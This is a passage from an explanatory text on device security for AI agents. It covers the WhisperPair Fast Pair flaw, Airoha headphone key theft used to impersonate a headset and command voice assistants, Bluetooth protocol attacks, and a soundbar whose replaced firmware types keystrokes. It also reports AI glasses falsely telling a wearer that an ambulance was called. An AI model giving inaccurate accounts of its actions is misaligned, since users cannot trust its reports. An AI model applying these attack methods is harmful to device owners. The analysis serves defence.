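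In Fast Pair, an accessory's "owner" meant the first account to store a key, and the accessory had no record of whether the person who bought it had agreed. An agent that accepted commands from any account listed as the owner would therefore be trusting that account without knowing whether the buyer had consented.

### Why certified products failed

Before a manufacturer can declare that its earbuds support Fast Pair, it has to register the model with Google, run an app called the Validator, submit the app's report and send samples to a Google-approved laboratory. The 17 vulnerable products had all passed these checks.

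The rule was in the specification, which lists it as a mandatory test. The firmware needs only one check to enforce it, which ignores requests from unknown phones when pairing mode is off. Without that check, the product still pairs and plays music normally for its owner, so a developer who tests only whether pairing works will never discover that the check is missing.

Finding the omission requires trying an action that should fail, and neither the Validator nor the laboratories did this effectively. Duttagupta and colleagues could not run the Validator themselves because Google restricts it to manufacturers. They inferred the gap in its testing from the products that had passed, and Google confirmed finding shortcomings in the app. The researchers also learned in meetings that accessory makers, including Sony, JBL and Google, often omit the condition, and that some chip makers supply firmware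 that departs from the specification. Google's Pixel Buds Pro 2 were among the products that failed.

Developers could easily make the same omission in an agent. Suppose the agent is meant to ask the wearer before any payment above 100 euros. A test that confirms that Lee receives 900 euros will pass whether or not the agent asked. The developers also need to test that no money is sent if the wearer refuses or never answers.

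### Google's response and the state of the patches

The researchers reported the flaw on 14 August 2025 and agreed to keep it confidential for 150 days. Google rated it critical, its highest category, and paid them $15,000. According to Fox News' *Google Fast Pair flaw lets hackers hijack headphones*, Google began sending recommended patches to headphone manufacturers in early September and has patched its own Pixel headphones. Google also told the researchers that it had updated the laboratory tests and that the Validator now rejects accessories that break the rule.

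Those changes help with new products. Earbuds that people already own need new firmware from their manufacturer, as Android Authority's *Update your headphones* (2026) stressed, and updating the phone doesn't fix them. The public record of the flaw could mislead people about this, because an entry reproduced in the vulnerability database GCVE (2026) names the affected product as the Android kernel, the core of the phone's operating system.

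Many manufacturers have released patches, though not necessarily for every vulnerable model. The Tech Outlook's *Nothing fixes Google Fast Pair vulnerability issue on 2025 audio models* reported that the company Nothing had fixed its 2025 products but would take longer with its older Ear (1) earbuds. Owners usually have to install the manufacturer's app to get a patch, and many people never do that for a pair of earbuds.

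Owners cannot always install a patch, even when one exists. The CERT Coordination Center's *Skullcandy Dime 3 wireless earbuds contain an unauthenticated Bluetooth pairing vulnerability* (September 2026) described earbuds that pair with unknown devices because of a separate flaw, a missing pairing check in software for Airoha chips. Skullcandy has a corrected firmware version, but its app cannot load it onto this model, and the center knew of no other way for consumers to install it.

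Google also changed Find Hub to limit the tracking, but Particle News' *WhisperPair flaw exposes Fast Pair audio devices to hijacking and tracking* mentions a reported workaround. The same article says Google had seen no real attacks. The US cybersecurity agency CISA likewise entered "none" under exploitation when the record appeared on 15 January 2026. This is only mildly reassuring, because few people would report a takeover that resembles a dropped connection.

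Assessments of the severity differ. Intruder's *CVE-2025-36911* (2026) lists a score of 7.1 out of 10, which counts as high but not critical. The score is based on a high impact on confidentiality and a low impact on integrity, so it mainly reflects the risk of eavesdropping. That seems reasonable for headphones that play music, but the score may be too low for earbuds through which an agent asks its user to approve payments.

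### IntentPair: making the button part of the key

Duttagupta and colleagues propose a change to Fast Pair that would make the missing check much harder to miss. They call it IntentPair.

In Fast Pair as it stands, the phone and the earbuds each compute a shared secret z from the key agreement and derive the session key K from z. K is the same whether or not anyone has pressed the button, so the firmware must separately check whether the earbuds should go ahead, and an implementation can omit that check.

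IntentPair puts the answer into the calculation. When the earbuds enter pairing mode, they generate a random value I, broadcast it for as long as the mode lasts, and then erase it. Both devices derive the key in two steps:

PRK = Extract(I, z)

K = Expand(PRK, T)

Extract mixes I and z into an intermediate key, PRK. Expand derives the session key, K, from PRK and ties it to T, the record of the messages exchanged so far. The full formula also includes a fixed label and the key length. The earbuds begin Bluetooth pairing only if the phone's encrypted message verifies under K. Outside pairing mode there is no I, so the earbuds cannot compute K or verify the message, and the attempt ends with an error.

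Fast Pair currently enforces its rule with a line of code that stops the firmware, which could otherwise continue. IntentPair replaces this software check with a cryptographic condition, under which the firmware lacks something it needs to continue.

The practical advantage is that a developer's mistake is caught early. If the firmware leaves I out of the formula, the earbuds derive a different key than the owner's phone does and fail to pair with any device that follows the protocol. Someone will notice this on the first day of testing. The omission behind WhisperPair could go unnoticed until the products were on sale because everything still worked.

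The firmware still has to create I only in pairing mode, erase it afterwards and treat a missing I as an error. Firmware that kept using an old value would bring the original problem back. But a developer would have to make an active mistake, which is probably rarer than forgetting a line.

Old phones make IntentPair harder to deploy than it looks from the formula. The researchers say that manufacturers and phone makers could introduce it at different times, and that the extra computation is negligible. But an old phone would leave I out of the calculation and derive the wrong key. New earbuds would then have to refuse the phone or fall back on the old method, which depends entirely on the software check. The researchers support the design with mathematical proofs but report no trial on real earbuds. They discussed the proposal with Google while Google was planning its repairs.

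### The path for known owners

The owner's other devices still need to connect without the button, and IntentPair gives them a separate path. The earbuds send a new random challenge c. The device answers with

τ = MAC(ak, c ‖ T),

where ak is the account key and ‖ joins two pieces of data. A MAC, or message authentication code, is a short value that only someone with the key can compute. If τ is correct, both sides derive the session key as before, with a value computed from ak and c in place of I. As in ordinary Bluetooth authentication, the new challenge rules out replays.

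Here the earbuds can verify more than on the first path, because the check shows that the device holds a particular secret and answered just now. What this shows about the person depends on how the device and the earbuds came to share that secret. If a stranger took over the earbuds and stored an account key before the manufacturer fixed the flaw, that key is as valid as the owner's, and IntentPair would accept it. New firmware alone may not remove the key, so an owner who suspects a takeover should reset the earbuds to factory settings after updating them.

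### What pairing mode proves

Duttagupta and colleagues derive an upper limit on an attacker's advantage against IntentPair, which is roughly the chance of breaking it:

Adv ≤ Adv(DDH) + Adv(MAC) + Adv(PRF) + Adv(AEAD) + q²/2^λ.

The first four terms are the chances of breaking the building blocks: the key agreement, the authentication code, the key derivation and the message encryption. The last term is the chance that two random values match, where q is the number of sessions and λ is the length of the values in bits. For a million sessions and 128-bit values, that chance is about 3 × 10⁻²⁷, so any meaningful risk comes from the building blocks, which are standard.

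One step of the proof assumes that the attacker does not know I, but in pairing mode the earbuds broadcast I to everyone in range. The paper's argument elsewhere that I need not be secret holds for an eavesdropper, who still lacks z, but not for a stranger who takes part in the key agreement and so has their own z. IntentPair therefore cannot keep strangers out while pairing mode is on.

Outside pairing mode, the earbuds have no I, so a stranger who recorded an earlier one gains nothing, and the protection does not depend on keeping I secret. WhisperPair exploited earbuds in this state, and IntentPair prevents that attack as long as the firmware handles I correctly.

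The button press proves that pairing mode was on, but it doesn't identify the phone that connected or the person who pressed the button. The risk is small in ordinary use because pairing mode is usually on only briefly, and an owner whose phone fails to connect will probably try again. The earbuds would need a second channel to establish which phone is connecting, such as the short-range tap in Bluetooth's out-of-band method.

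An agent can conclude from a correct pairing only that someone with access to the earbuds chose to connect a host on a certain day.

Duttagupta and colleagues also suggest two simpler measures. Where the protocol cannot change, the accessory could require a small gesture, such as a tap, before it accepts a new host. Phones could warn their owner when a known accessory connects to a new host. This warning would also help an agent, which could stop asking for approvals through the earbuds until the wearer has confirmed on the phone's screen that the new host is theirs.

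### Smart glasses that accept strangers

Fast Pair at least had a sound rule, and eight of the 25 accessories followed it. In September 2026, the security company Malwarebytes examined budget smart glasses that paired without real confirmation.

Two months later, the Dutch data protection authority published tests of six types of AI camera glasses on sale in the Netherlands. Faisal (2026) reports in *Dutch Privacy Watchdog Tells Consumers Not to Buy AI Smart Glasses* that people nearby could connect to the glasses. Because the glasses have a camera as well as a microphone, a stranger's connection may expose more than it would with earbuds.

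IntentPair would not help a product that is always ready to pair, because the value I would always exist and key derivation would succeed for anyone in range. The manufacturer has to give the owner a deliberate action to perform before a protocol can make the key depend on it.

The Dutch authority also found a failure that involved no attacker. During a simulated resuscitation, one pair of glasses repeatedly told the wearer that an ambulance was on its way, though nobody had called one. *Don't buy AI smart glasses, warns Dutch privacy watchdog* (Barlow, 2026) reports this false message and the authority's advice to consumers not to buy such glasses. Someone who hears "Lee's invoice is paid" through glasses or earbuds would likewise have to check the bank account to find out whether it is true, because the voice may come from a stranger's computer or from an agent that is wrong about what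 it has done.

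## Airoha headphones and the stolen pairing key

WhisperPair gives a stranger a new link key but doesn't reveal the owner's key. Also in 2025, researchers at the German security company ERNW found they could copy the owner's key from many popular headphones. They used the copied key to connect to the owner's phone as its trusted headset, which let them start the voice assistant and place calls. This attack is more dangerous for the wearer with the 900-euro invoice, because the phone would treat a stranger's command as the wearer's.

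### An open factory protocol

The flaws were in the software development kit that Airoha, a Taiwanese Bluetooth chipmaker, supplies with its chips. Headphone brands build their own firmware on this ready-made software, so the flaws reached products from Sony, Marshall, JBL and others.

ERNW's researchers found the problem while studying something else. According to Insinuator, the company's blog, they noticed an unfamiliar protocol called RACE in the traffic of an Airoha-based transmitter. The protocol contained factory debugging commands, some of which read and change a device's memory, and the same commands worked on headphones over Bluetooth. Heinze and Steinmetz recount in *Headphone Jacking* (2025), the slides of their first talk on the subject, that they realised only then that they had never paired their computer with the headphones.

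Airoha registered three vulnerabilities:

- CVE-2025-20700: the headphones accepted connections over Bluetooth Low Energy from devices they had never paired with.
- CVE-2025-20701: they did the same over Bluetooth Classic.
- CVE-2025-20702: a connected device could use the factory protocol to read and change the headphones' memory.

The missing check on Bluetooth Classic was enough to let a stranger record through the headphones' microphone, although the wearer's own audio usually dropped out when this happened. A Low Energy connection gave an attacker little without the factory protocol. With that protocol, an attacker could steal link keys from the headphones' memory, which stored them with a list of paired devices.

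CVE-2025-20702 would matter even in headphones that require pairing. A borrowed laptop that had once paired with the headphones could presumably read the key they share with the owner's phone.

Copying the key leaves the original in place, so the headphones keep working and the owner notices nothing missing. Afterwards, the thief no longer needs to be near the headphones, only near the phone.

### Why the phone could not tell

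The response that the phone expects when headphones reconnect is, in simplified form,

r = f(K, a, c),

where K is the link key, a is the headphones' Bluetooth address, c is the phone's random challenge and f is a public function. The address is an identifier, not a secret, and another device can use it. Two devices with the same K and the same a return the same r for every challenge. A fresh challenge defeats a replay, but not a thief who has the key and can calculate a new response.

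The phone thus learns that its partner possesses a secret, but not which device that is. In the notation of Lampson and colleagues, with E for the earbuds and X for a thief who has a copy of the key, all that follows from "K says s" is

E says s, or X says s.

Nothing alerts the phone that another device has the stolen pairing key. The phone still treats any device with that key as the headphones, which is now a mistake, and repeating the Bluetooth check will not reveal it.

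If a chip had calculated the response internally and never released the key, someone who could read the rest of the memory could not have read the key. This would have protected the headphones from impersonation, but the phone still could not have verified whose voice they were transmitting.

### Commands from a false headset

A false headset has the same control over calls and the assistant as a real one. Heinze and Steinmetz add that it can read caller information and move the sound of a call between phone and headset. They also found that most operating systems now prevent headphones from posing as an input device and typing on the phone. Phone makers have evidently considered what an accessory might do beyond its purpose, at least for typing.

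The false headset could always get the phone's number, but it could read contacts and call history only if the owner had given the real headphones access to them during pairing. This limited permission resembles the qualified handoff that Lampson and colleagues describe, although an impostor gets whatever access the handoff includes.

Insinuator's *Security Advisory* of June 2025 reports a test of the whole attack, in which researchers stole the key and used it to place a call from the victim's phone to a number they chose. Under the right conditions, they could then listen to conversations near the phone. The owner could notice the call on the screen, so the attack works best when nobody is looking at the phone.

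The voice assistant is the more important route for an agent. When a headset starts the assistant, its signal replaces the wake word. Apple's speaker check covers only the wake word, so it has nothing to compare, and the lock is the only one of the three usual checks that still applies.

In December 2025 the researchers presented their work at 39C3, a large hacker conference in Hamburg. Insinuator had announced that they would use the false headset to take over the victim's WhatsApp and Amazon accounts. Šlerka (2026), in *Your Headphones Could Be Listening*, reports that they demonstrated both. Many online services treat control of a phone number as evidence of identity, so a device that can handle calls can help an attacker take over accounts that have nothing to do with headphones.

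Airoha disputed how serious this was. Heise's *Zero-day* reported in June 2025 that ERNW rated the severity of the factory protocol at 9.6 out of 10, which counts as critical, while Airoha pointed to the complexity of the attacks and saw no effect on the connected phone. Airoha's view that the phone was unaffected is hard to reconcile with the call in ERNW's test.

Airoha had a better case on complexity. The attacker has to be within about ten metres, and ERNW itself wrote in June that an attack took a lot of skill and made sense only against people such as journalists, diplomats and dissidents. The skill required fell after ERNW published the details in December. Šlerka still rates the risk to an average person as low because a thief has easier methods, such as fraudulent emails. Both assessments concern phones that call and send messages. If the phone can also transfer 900 euros on a spoken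 command, attackers have reason to target more owners.

### What a locked phone still allows

According to ERNW, a locked iPhone limited the damage. Siri was available on the lock screen by default and would send text messages and make calls, but it would not give access to notes or location. These limits protect private information better than they prevent false commands. The phone would still have sent a text to the user's employer, which can have consequences.

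After those tests, Apple launched a new version of Siri, called Siri AI, as a beta for English-language devices on 14 September 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Siri AI Is Finally Here With iOS 27*. Siri AI can use tools inside other companies' apps if their developers support this. MacRumors' examples include answering an email, sending someone the day's photos and moving a meeting.

Apple's *IntentAuthenticationPolicy* lets developers choose whether each such action may run at any time, only after authentication, or only after the person unlocks the device on which it runs. If the developer chooses nothing, Apple's *authenticationPolicy* specifies that the first rule applies, so the action runs even on a locked device. That default is convenient for a timer, but in a banking app, a developer who overlooked the setting would leave payments available on the lock screen unless another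 check blocked them.

Apple's *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*, an exchange on its developer forum, describes a system that assesses the risk of an action as it happens and can require confirmation or an unlocked device. Developers can also set these requirements themselves. The answer does not specify which actions count as risky, so the developer of a payment app would do better to set the strictest requirement than to rely on Apple's assessment.

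Google asks the owner to decide more of this in advance. Google's *How your Gemini mobile app can help when your phone is locked* describes one switch for using Gemini without unlocking the phone and another for calls and text messages. With the necessary permissions, Gemini can create reminders, events and notes on a locked phone, and it can control most smart-home devices, but the owner has to unlock the phone before Gemini reads their calendar. According to Google's *Control your Android mobile device & apps with Utilities*, the owner has to turn on both switches and a further setting for sensitive notifications before Gemini can read and answer notifications on the lock screen.

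Google's *Use Gemini on your headphones* describes a setting called "Only require one unlock" that relaxes these rules. Once the owner puts on compatible headphones and unlocks the phone, Gemini responds as if the phone were unlocked until the headphones come off. The setting works only with headphones that can detect whether someone is wearing them.

This is a reasonable convenience for someone on a run with the phone in a pocket. But the unlocked state lasts as long as the headphones are on, perhaps for hours, and the phone relies on a sensor in the accessory to end it. ERNW did not report testing this setting, so its results do not show whether a false headset could exploit it. For a payment, it is safer to ignore the earlier unlock and ask for a new one.

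Owners who don't need an assistant on the lock screen can turn it off there. *AIOS 26 007200*, an entry in a security checklist for organisations that manage iPhones, requires them to do this with Siri. Lock-screen limits don't apply once the phone is unlocked. If a false headset starts the assistant while the owner is reading the news on the phone, the owner has unlocked the phone but someone else is giving the command.

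### Flaws in Bluetooth itself

The phones in ERNW's tests followed the Bluetooth standard, and the mistake was in the headphones. Three earlier discoveries concerned the standard itself, and none required a stolen link key.

Daniele Antonioli, Nils Ole Tippenhauer and Kasper Rasmussen published the KNOB (Key Negotiation of Bluetooth) attack in 2019. After two devices authenticate each other, they derive a temporary key to encrypt the connection and agree on its strength, which the standard allowed to be as low as one byte. Nothing protected this agreement, so an attacker within range could force the lowest value, which leaves only 256 possible keys, and then read and change the traffic. A phone could therefore verify the right headphones and still receive messages they never sent. The Bluetooth SIG changed the standard to recommend at least seven bytes, or about 7 × 10¹⁶ possible keys, and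 makers of phones and computers released updates.

In 2020, the same three researchers published BIAS (Bluetooth Impersonation Attacks), which targeted the identity check. The older form of Bluetooth authentication allows one-way checks, so an impostor could take the role of the device that asks for proof of the link key and never have to prove that it had the key itself. Devices that supported the newer, mutual form were also vulnerable, because the impostor could claim to support only the older one. The researchers tested about 30 devices, and all of them accepted an impostor that did not have the link key. The impostor still lacked the key that encrypts the traffic, so BIAS alone gave an attacker less than ERNW's stolen key did. The Bluetooth SIG announced that it would require mutual authentication in the older procedure and limit when devices may switch roles. It also advised manufacturers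 to check for a fallback to weaker encryption.

Two Bluetooth devices should derive a new encryption key for each connection, so that someone who breaks one key learns nothing about earlier or later conversations. Antonioli's BLUFFS (2023), named after this forward and future secrecy, showed that an attacker could influence the values meant to make each key new, so that the devices repeatedly derived the same weak key. Breaking that key once was enough to impersonate a device in other sessions. A successful connection was therefore weaker evidence of a fresh exchange than the standard was meant to provide. The Bluetooth SIG advised manufacturers to refuse connections with keys below seven bytes, and to require the full 16 where devices can always use the strongest security mode. Antonioli also proposed a new derivation to which both devices contribute fresh values.

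Bluetooth has long had problems with device identity. Two May 2021 entries in the Bluetooth SIG's list of security notices describe impersonation during pairing. One covers PIN pairing in versions 1.0B to 5.2 of the standard, and the other covers passkey entry in versions 2.1 to 5.2.

Given this history, a phone that passes a command to an agent could include the length of the encryption key and whether both devices proved their identity. The agent could then refuse to make payments on a command from a weakly protected headset. This would help against the weaknesses behind KNOB and BIAS, but it would not expose a stolen Airoha key, because an impostor with that key passes mutual authentication and gets full-strength encryption.

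### From the chip maker to the owner

ERNW reported the flaws to Airoha on 25 March 2025. Airoha first replied on 27 May, nine weeks later, although its website promised an answer within three to five days. It sent its customers a corrected development kit eight days later, on 4 June. Šlerka describes the company's response as relatively quick, but this is true only of the period after its first reply.

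While they waited, the researchers wrote to three headphone makers. Beyerdynamic replied within days, prompted by the coming EU Cyber Resilience Act. Marshall sent automatic replies. Sony wanted reports submitted through its reward programme, whose terms would have barred ERNW from sharing the flaw with Airoha or other manufacturers. Such terms may suit a flaw in one company's product, but they make it harder to fix a component that many companies use.

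On 26 June, ERNW published a warning without the technical details. The warning listed 29 models that the researchers had been able to check, 14 of them from Sony. Not every model had all three flaws. Jabra's Elite 8 Active earbuds, for example, enforced pairing, probably because Jabra had changed Airoha's software or its settings. The researchers estimated that more than 100 models were affected, but nobody could compile a full list. Some brands did not know that their products contained an Airoha chip, because they had left the Bluetooth part to a subcontractor.

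Airoha's fix had not yet reached owners. When heise looked up the listed models in June, it found no firmware information for just under half of them, because their makers release updates only through their apps. For the others, the latest firmware dated from 27 May or earlier, before Airoha's fix existed. A brand that watched only the public vulnerability catalogue would not have learned of the problem until 4 August, when the entry for the factory protocol, reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-20702* (2025), appeared.

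ERNW published the full details on 27 December, partly so that owners could check their own headphones. By then it knew of security updates only from Jabra, Marshall and Beyerdynamic, though other makers may have fixed their products without announcing it. Jabra published the most complete information, including a list of all its affected models, even though its earbuds had been less exposed than many others.

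Uncertainty about which devices are affected can also lead to excessive caution. Šlerka reports that in January 2026, Danish police received an order to turn off Bluetooth on all their devices after a warning about the Fast Pair flaw. The order named Apple's AirPods, although neither the Fast Pair flaw nor Airoha's affects them.

Apple's Beats Studio Buds were also affected, though they were not among ERNW's 29 models. Apple's *About the security content of Beats Firmware Update 1B211* (2026) announced a fix for them on 16 June 2026, a year after Airoha supplied its own. The update installs automatically while the earbuds are paired with an iPhone, iPad or Mac and within range of it, so owners don't need to find and open a separate app.

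Apple describes the danger more narrowly than ERNW does. Its notice refers to a device that is not yet paired and actively looking for a connection, whereas ERNW described headphones that accepted connections from strangers at any time. The Beats earbuds may have been less exposed than other products, or Apple may have described the same fault more cautiously. The notice covers only CVE-2025-20701, the missing check on Bluetooth Classic, and gives no indication that anyone could read link keys from these earbuds.

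Skullcandy's Dime 3 earbuds, whose owners could not install a fix, lacked the same check. The CERT Coordination Center informed Skullcandy in July 2026 and published its warning on 8 September, 15 months after Airoha's fix. When a stranger connects, the earbuds announce "New device paired", but only after pairing is complete, so the wearer has no chance to refuse. The stranger's device can then reconnect automatically whenever it is in range. An agent on the wearer's phone gets no warning unless the wearer reacts to the announcement.

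A firmware update prevents further thefts, but the phone still accepts a key that someone copied earlier. The owner has to delete the pairing and pair the devices again to create a new link key. Insinuator also recommends removing unused headphones from the phone's list of paired devices. Headphones that someone sold two years ago may still hold a key that the seller's phone accepts.

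## The Katana soundbar and unsigned firmware

Pairing again shuts out a copy of the headphones. It doesn't help if someone has replaced the software in the genuine accessory, because that accessory receives the new key. In June 2026, the security researcher Rasmus Moorats showed that a stranger could replace the firmware of a popular soundbar from across a room.

### Replacing the firmware from a distance

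The Sound Blaster Katana V2X, made by the Singapore company Creative, is a speaker with built-in microphones that connects to a computer by USB. A phone app can change its settings over Bluetooth. Moorats reports in *Pwnd Blaster* (2026), a post on his blog nns.ee, that the speaker accepted new firmware over Bluetooth from a device that had never paired with it, at a range of about 15 metres.

The Katana soundbar did not verify who had made its firmware. It obeyed commands over USB only after the computer had authenticated itself, but it obeyed the same commands from anyone over Bluetooth. Creative's phone app told owners to press the power button to pair, which looked like a request for consent, but the soundbar did not require the press.

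Moorats's upload took about ten minutes. The owner could not prevent it by turning off Bluetooth, because the speaker had no apparent setting for that and kept Bluetooth on even in sleep mode. Moorats first changed only the word the speaker displays at startup, then altered the firmware so that the speaker also presented itself to the computer as a keyboard. After a restart, the speaker typed a harmless line, pressed Enter and still worked as a speaker. Moorats did not build a version that eavesdrops, though he points out that the microphones would allow it. He also warns that altered firmware could block later updates, so the owner might never be able to remove it.

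He later confirmed the flaws on the older Katana V2 and thought it reasonable to assume the Katana SE had them too. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-55981* (2026), a catalogue entry for the firmware flaw, lists all three models and rates the flaw critical.

### Creative's response

Moorats could not find a security contact at Creative, so in April he wrote twice through its support form. (Creative later explained that its system had flagged his message as spam.) He then asked SingCERT, Singapore's computer emergency response team, to act as an intermediary, but SingCERT also had trouble getting an answer. On 3 June SingCERT passed on Creative's conclusion that the finding was not a vulnerability because it "does not present a cybersecurity risk".

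Moorats published his report the same day. Creative announced a thorough investigation one day later, according to Security Point Break's *creative soundbar hack hits a bad note* (2026). By 18 June it had confirmed the flaws and told Moorats that it was developing fixes. The flaws had not changed since April, so the publicity probably changed the company's mind.

In July, Moorats reported in nns.ee's *Bypassing the Sound Blaster's new firmware signature check* that Creative's first update, released on 25 June, was insufficient because its signature check did not cover everything the speaker installed and Bluetooth commands still required no authentication. He judged that a second update, released on 2 July, fixed the signature check. Creative promised Bluetooth authentication in later updates and released another version on 27 August, so owners should install that version or a newer one.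 Since the June update, they can also turn off Bluetooth Low Energy by holding down two buttons, but the phone app then stops working.

On 16 November, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Alerts* announced fixes for several flaws in Creative's Android packages, firmware installers and drivers, without naming the Katana. Creative also now has a reporting form. Under the form's terms, set out in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Creative asks researchers to keep findings confidential during an investigation, and to bear confidentiality in mind even if it decides against a fix. Moorats might have kept quiet under such terms in June, when Creative saw nothing to fix.

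### Checksums and signatures

The Katana checked new firmware before installing it, but only with a checksum, a short value computed from a file. The sender attaches the checksum, and the receiver recomputes it to see whether the file arrived intact.

Suppose Lee's invoice gives the account number 4417, and the checksum is the sum of the digits, 16. If an error in transmission turns the number into 4457, the digits add up to 20 instead of 16, so the receiver notices the error. But a forger who wants the money to go to account 5528 can attach the matching checksum, 20, and the receiver will find nothing wrong.

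The Katana used SHA-256, a far stronger checksum for which nobody can feasibly construct two files with the same value. Moorats got around this by computing a new checksum for his altered file, as anyone could, so he didn't need to match Creative's.

A signature requires a secret. The manufacturer signs with a private key that it never gives out, and it builds the matching public key into every device. RSA, a well-known signature method, works with very small numbers as follows. The manufacturer signs a checksum h by computing

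s = h⁷ mod 33,

where "mod 33" means the remainder after division by 33. The receiver accepts the signature s if

s³ mod 33 = h.

The numbers 3 and 33 are public, and 7 is secret. For the genuine invoice, h is 16 and s is 25. The receiver computes 25³ = 15,625, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33, matching h. The forged invoice has the checksum 20, so the old signature doesn't match, and the forger needs the secret 7 to compute a new one. Anyone could find the secret by trial and error with numbers this small, but not with keys of realistic length.

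Creative's updated firmware uses a different signature method, Ed25519, for the same purpose. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key approved the exact data it covers. It doesn't show that the software is free of mistakes, and it doesn't protect data outside its coverage, which was the weakness of the June update.

### Secure boot and old versions

A device with signed updates checks the signature before it installs new firmware, but an attacker can still change the software in other ways, such as writing directly to the memory chip or exploiting a flaw in a running program. Secure boot therefore repeats the check whenever the device starts. A small program that nobody can alter, usually fixed in the chip at the factory, verifies the signature on the next program before starting it. That program verifies the one after it, and so on up to the main firmware. If a check fails,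 the device stops or loads a recovery version. Secure boot does not detect changes made in working memory after startup, though a restart normally removes them.

Neither check stops someone from installing an old version. Suppose version 1 of some earbuds' firmware has a flaw that version 2 fixes. The manufacturer signed both, so version 1's signature is still valid, and an attacker who can install firmware can restore the flaw by installing version 1. To prevent this, the device stores the lowest version number it will accept in memory that only allows the number to increase. After the update to version 2, it refuses version 1. The signature has to cover the version number, or an attacker could relabel the old file.

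These protections also restrict the owner. Moorats writes that, as a hacker, he likes being able to change a device he has bought, but as a security professional he considers the complete lack of protection bad practice. While Creative was still denying the problem, he offered owners modified firmware that blocked the Bluetooth commands. It worked only because the speaker accepted firmware that Creative had not signed. Creative then took its firmware downloads offline, which disabled his tool before the company had a fix. Some phones let the owner unlock the device to install other software. A speaker could do the same if unlocking required a physical action that nobody can perform over Bluetooth.

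### Keystrokes that nobody typed

When someone plugs in a USB device, the device sends the computer a list of its functions, and the computer normally accepts the list without checking it. The Katana's official firmware already listed a control for volume and playback. The altered firmware added a keyboard to the list, and the computer accepted that too.

Computers treat keyboard input as coming from the person at the keyboard. Ars Technica's *How a USB-connected speaker can infect a PC without ever being touched* (2026) notes that operating system makers take many steps to stop their products from accepting commands from remote devices. Those steps did not help here, because the keystrokes came from a device on the owner's desk.

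In the notation of Lampson and colleagues, let C be the USB cable, S the speaker and U the user. The premise C ⇒ S is about as safe as such a premise can be, because the cable runs directly to the speaker. The computer also treats keystrokes from the speaker as the user's, which relies on the premise S ⇒ U. That premise is false once a stranger controls the firmware. Better encryption or authentication on the cable would only make it more certain that the false keystrokes came from the real speaker.

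If the wearer's agent ran on this computer, "pay Lee's invoice" could arrive as typed text without anyone touching a key. A question in the same window, such as "Pay 900 euros?", would add little protection, because a device that can type the command can also type "yes". The speaker has no access to the screen, so its typing may land in the wrong window, and a locked computer would treat it as a password attempt. These limits probably wouldn't stop a patient attacker. It is safer to ask for approval on a device the speaker cannot operate, such as the wearer's phone.

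The computer could also require the owner's approval before accepting a new keyboard, particularly from a device it has already identified as a speaker. This is awkward for a desktop computer's first keyboard, since the owner may have no other way to respond. The computer would have to accept that keyboard without approval and require approval for later ones.

### Device attestation in Matter

Attestation would be better evidence of what the computer is connected to than the device's own list of functions. Matter, a smart-home standard backed by companies including Apple, Google, Amazon and Samsung, already requires it. The Connectivity Standards Alliance, an industry group, runs the standard and certifies products such as lamps, locks and thermostats.

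Every certified device has its own private key and a certificate, a signed statement that links the matching public key to a manufacturer and a product. According to Matter Handbook's *Attestation*, the host verifies the device during setup as follows:

1. The host sends the device a random 32-byte number, n.
2. The device returns the signature σ = Sign(k, A ‖ c). Here k is its private key, and A is a package that contains n and a declaration by the Alliance that this model passed its compliance tests. The value c comes from the encrypted session between the two devices.
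3. The host checks σ against the public key in the device's certificate. The fresh values n and c rule out replays.
4. The host follows the chain of certificates. An intermediate authority has signed the device's certificate, and a root authority has signed the intermediate one. The host accepts only root authorities that the Alliance has approved, and it checks whether anyone has revoked the certificates of the two authorities.
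5. The host verifies the Alliance's signature on the declaration and checks that the manufacturer and product numbers agree throughout.

According to Google's *Attestation*, the host learns that a certified manufacturer made the device, that the device is genuine, and that it has passed the compliance tests. None of this identifies the software that is running. The device may also include digests of its firmware, which the host can compare with a public ledger, but this is optional and suits only products in which a secure boot environment handles the attestation key. The ledger could support this check because, according to Silicon Labs' *Matter Distributed Compliance Ledger*, it records the certification status of each software version.

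Without the digests, a device with altered firmware can pass verification. If the main firmware can access the private key, altered firmware can also use it to produce a valid signature. The manufacturer has to keep the key in a separate part of the chip that takes its own measurement of the firmware and includes the result in what it signs.

### Flaws in certified software

Software with a correct digest may still be flawed. *What's the Matter?* (Duttagupta, Kolozyan et al., 2025), a study from the KU Leuven group behind WhisperPair, examined the Matter standard and an official JavaScript software kit that had passed Matter certification. To set up a Matter device, the owner normally scans a code that contains an eight-digit passcode. The device should leave setup mode after 20 wrong attempts. At that point, the kit logged that it was cancelling setup but kept accepting attempts, counting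 them as 21 of 20 and 22 of 20.

By the group's measurements, trying all of the roughly 100 million passcodes would take 3.15 years without the limit and 3.94 years with a restart after every 20 attempts. The limit added little time because the group's program restarted setup mode automatically. The standard calls for a physical action, such as a button press, for each restart. To try every passcode, an attacker would therefore need the owner to press the button about five million times, which no owner would do.

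The kit also accepted a new setup attempt while another was in progress, which could have let a stranger take over a device while its owner was setting it up. The developers have fixed both mistakes. The group used automated proofs to confirm that the normal key agreement between devices already in use keeps messages confidential and authenticates both sides. As with Fast Pair, the cryptography was mostly sound, but certification had not caught missing rules around it.

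Duttagupta and colleagues point out that setup can continue even if attestation fails. *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance* (Nino, Minning and Guan, 2026) found that most shop-bought Matter hosts, including Google Nest, let the user override a failed check. This is reasonable for a homemade lamp, but an agent should at least receive a record of the override, so that it can refuse to make payments on a command from that device.

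Matter also requires only the device to attest. The device gets no comparable proof about the host, so anyone can build a host that certified devices will talk to. After setup, the device identifies itself with a separate certificate. In tests by Nino and colleagues, this certificate was valid for more than ten years by default. They propose that the device and host attest to each other repeatedly. This would give the host a chance to notice firmware altered after setup, if the attestation includes the firmware digests.

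### What attestation would add for a soundbar

If the Katana had supported this kind of attestation, a digest could have shown that a speaker was running Creative's official firmware and was still open to attack, because the official version in early June let strangers replace it. After a stranger altered the firmware, the digest would no longer have matched. To detect both problems, the host would need a list of genuine versions and a current list of those with known flaws.

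The product number alone might have stopped the false keystrokes. Altered firmware can add a keyboard to the speaker's list of functions, but it cannot obtain a certificate for a keyboard. A computer that had verified it was connected to a soundbar could accept volume and playback controls and ignore any typing, whatever firmware the soundbar was running. This would apply the qualified handoff of Lampson and colleagues to a cable connection.

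The altered speaker could still withhold its certificate and present itself as an ordinary keyboard. To block this, the computer would have to reject every keyboard without a certificate, which today would exclude nearly all of them. An agent can apply the rule more narrowly. It can accept typed text from any keyboard for everyday tasks but require separate approval before it sends Lee 900 euros.

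## OpenClaw and the pairing of devices with an agent

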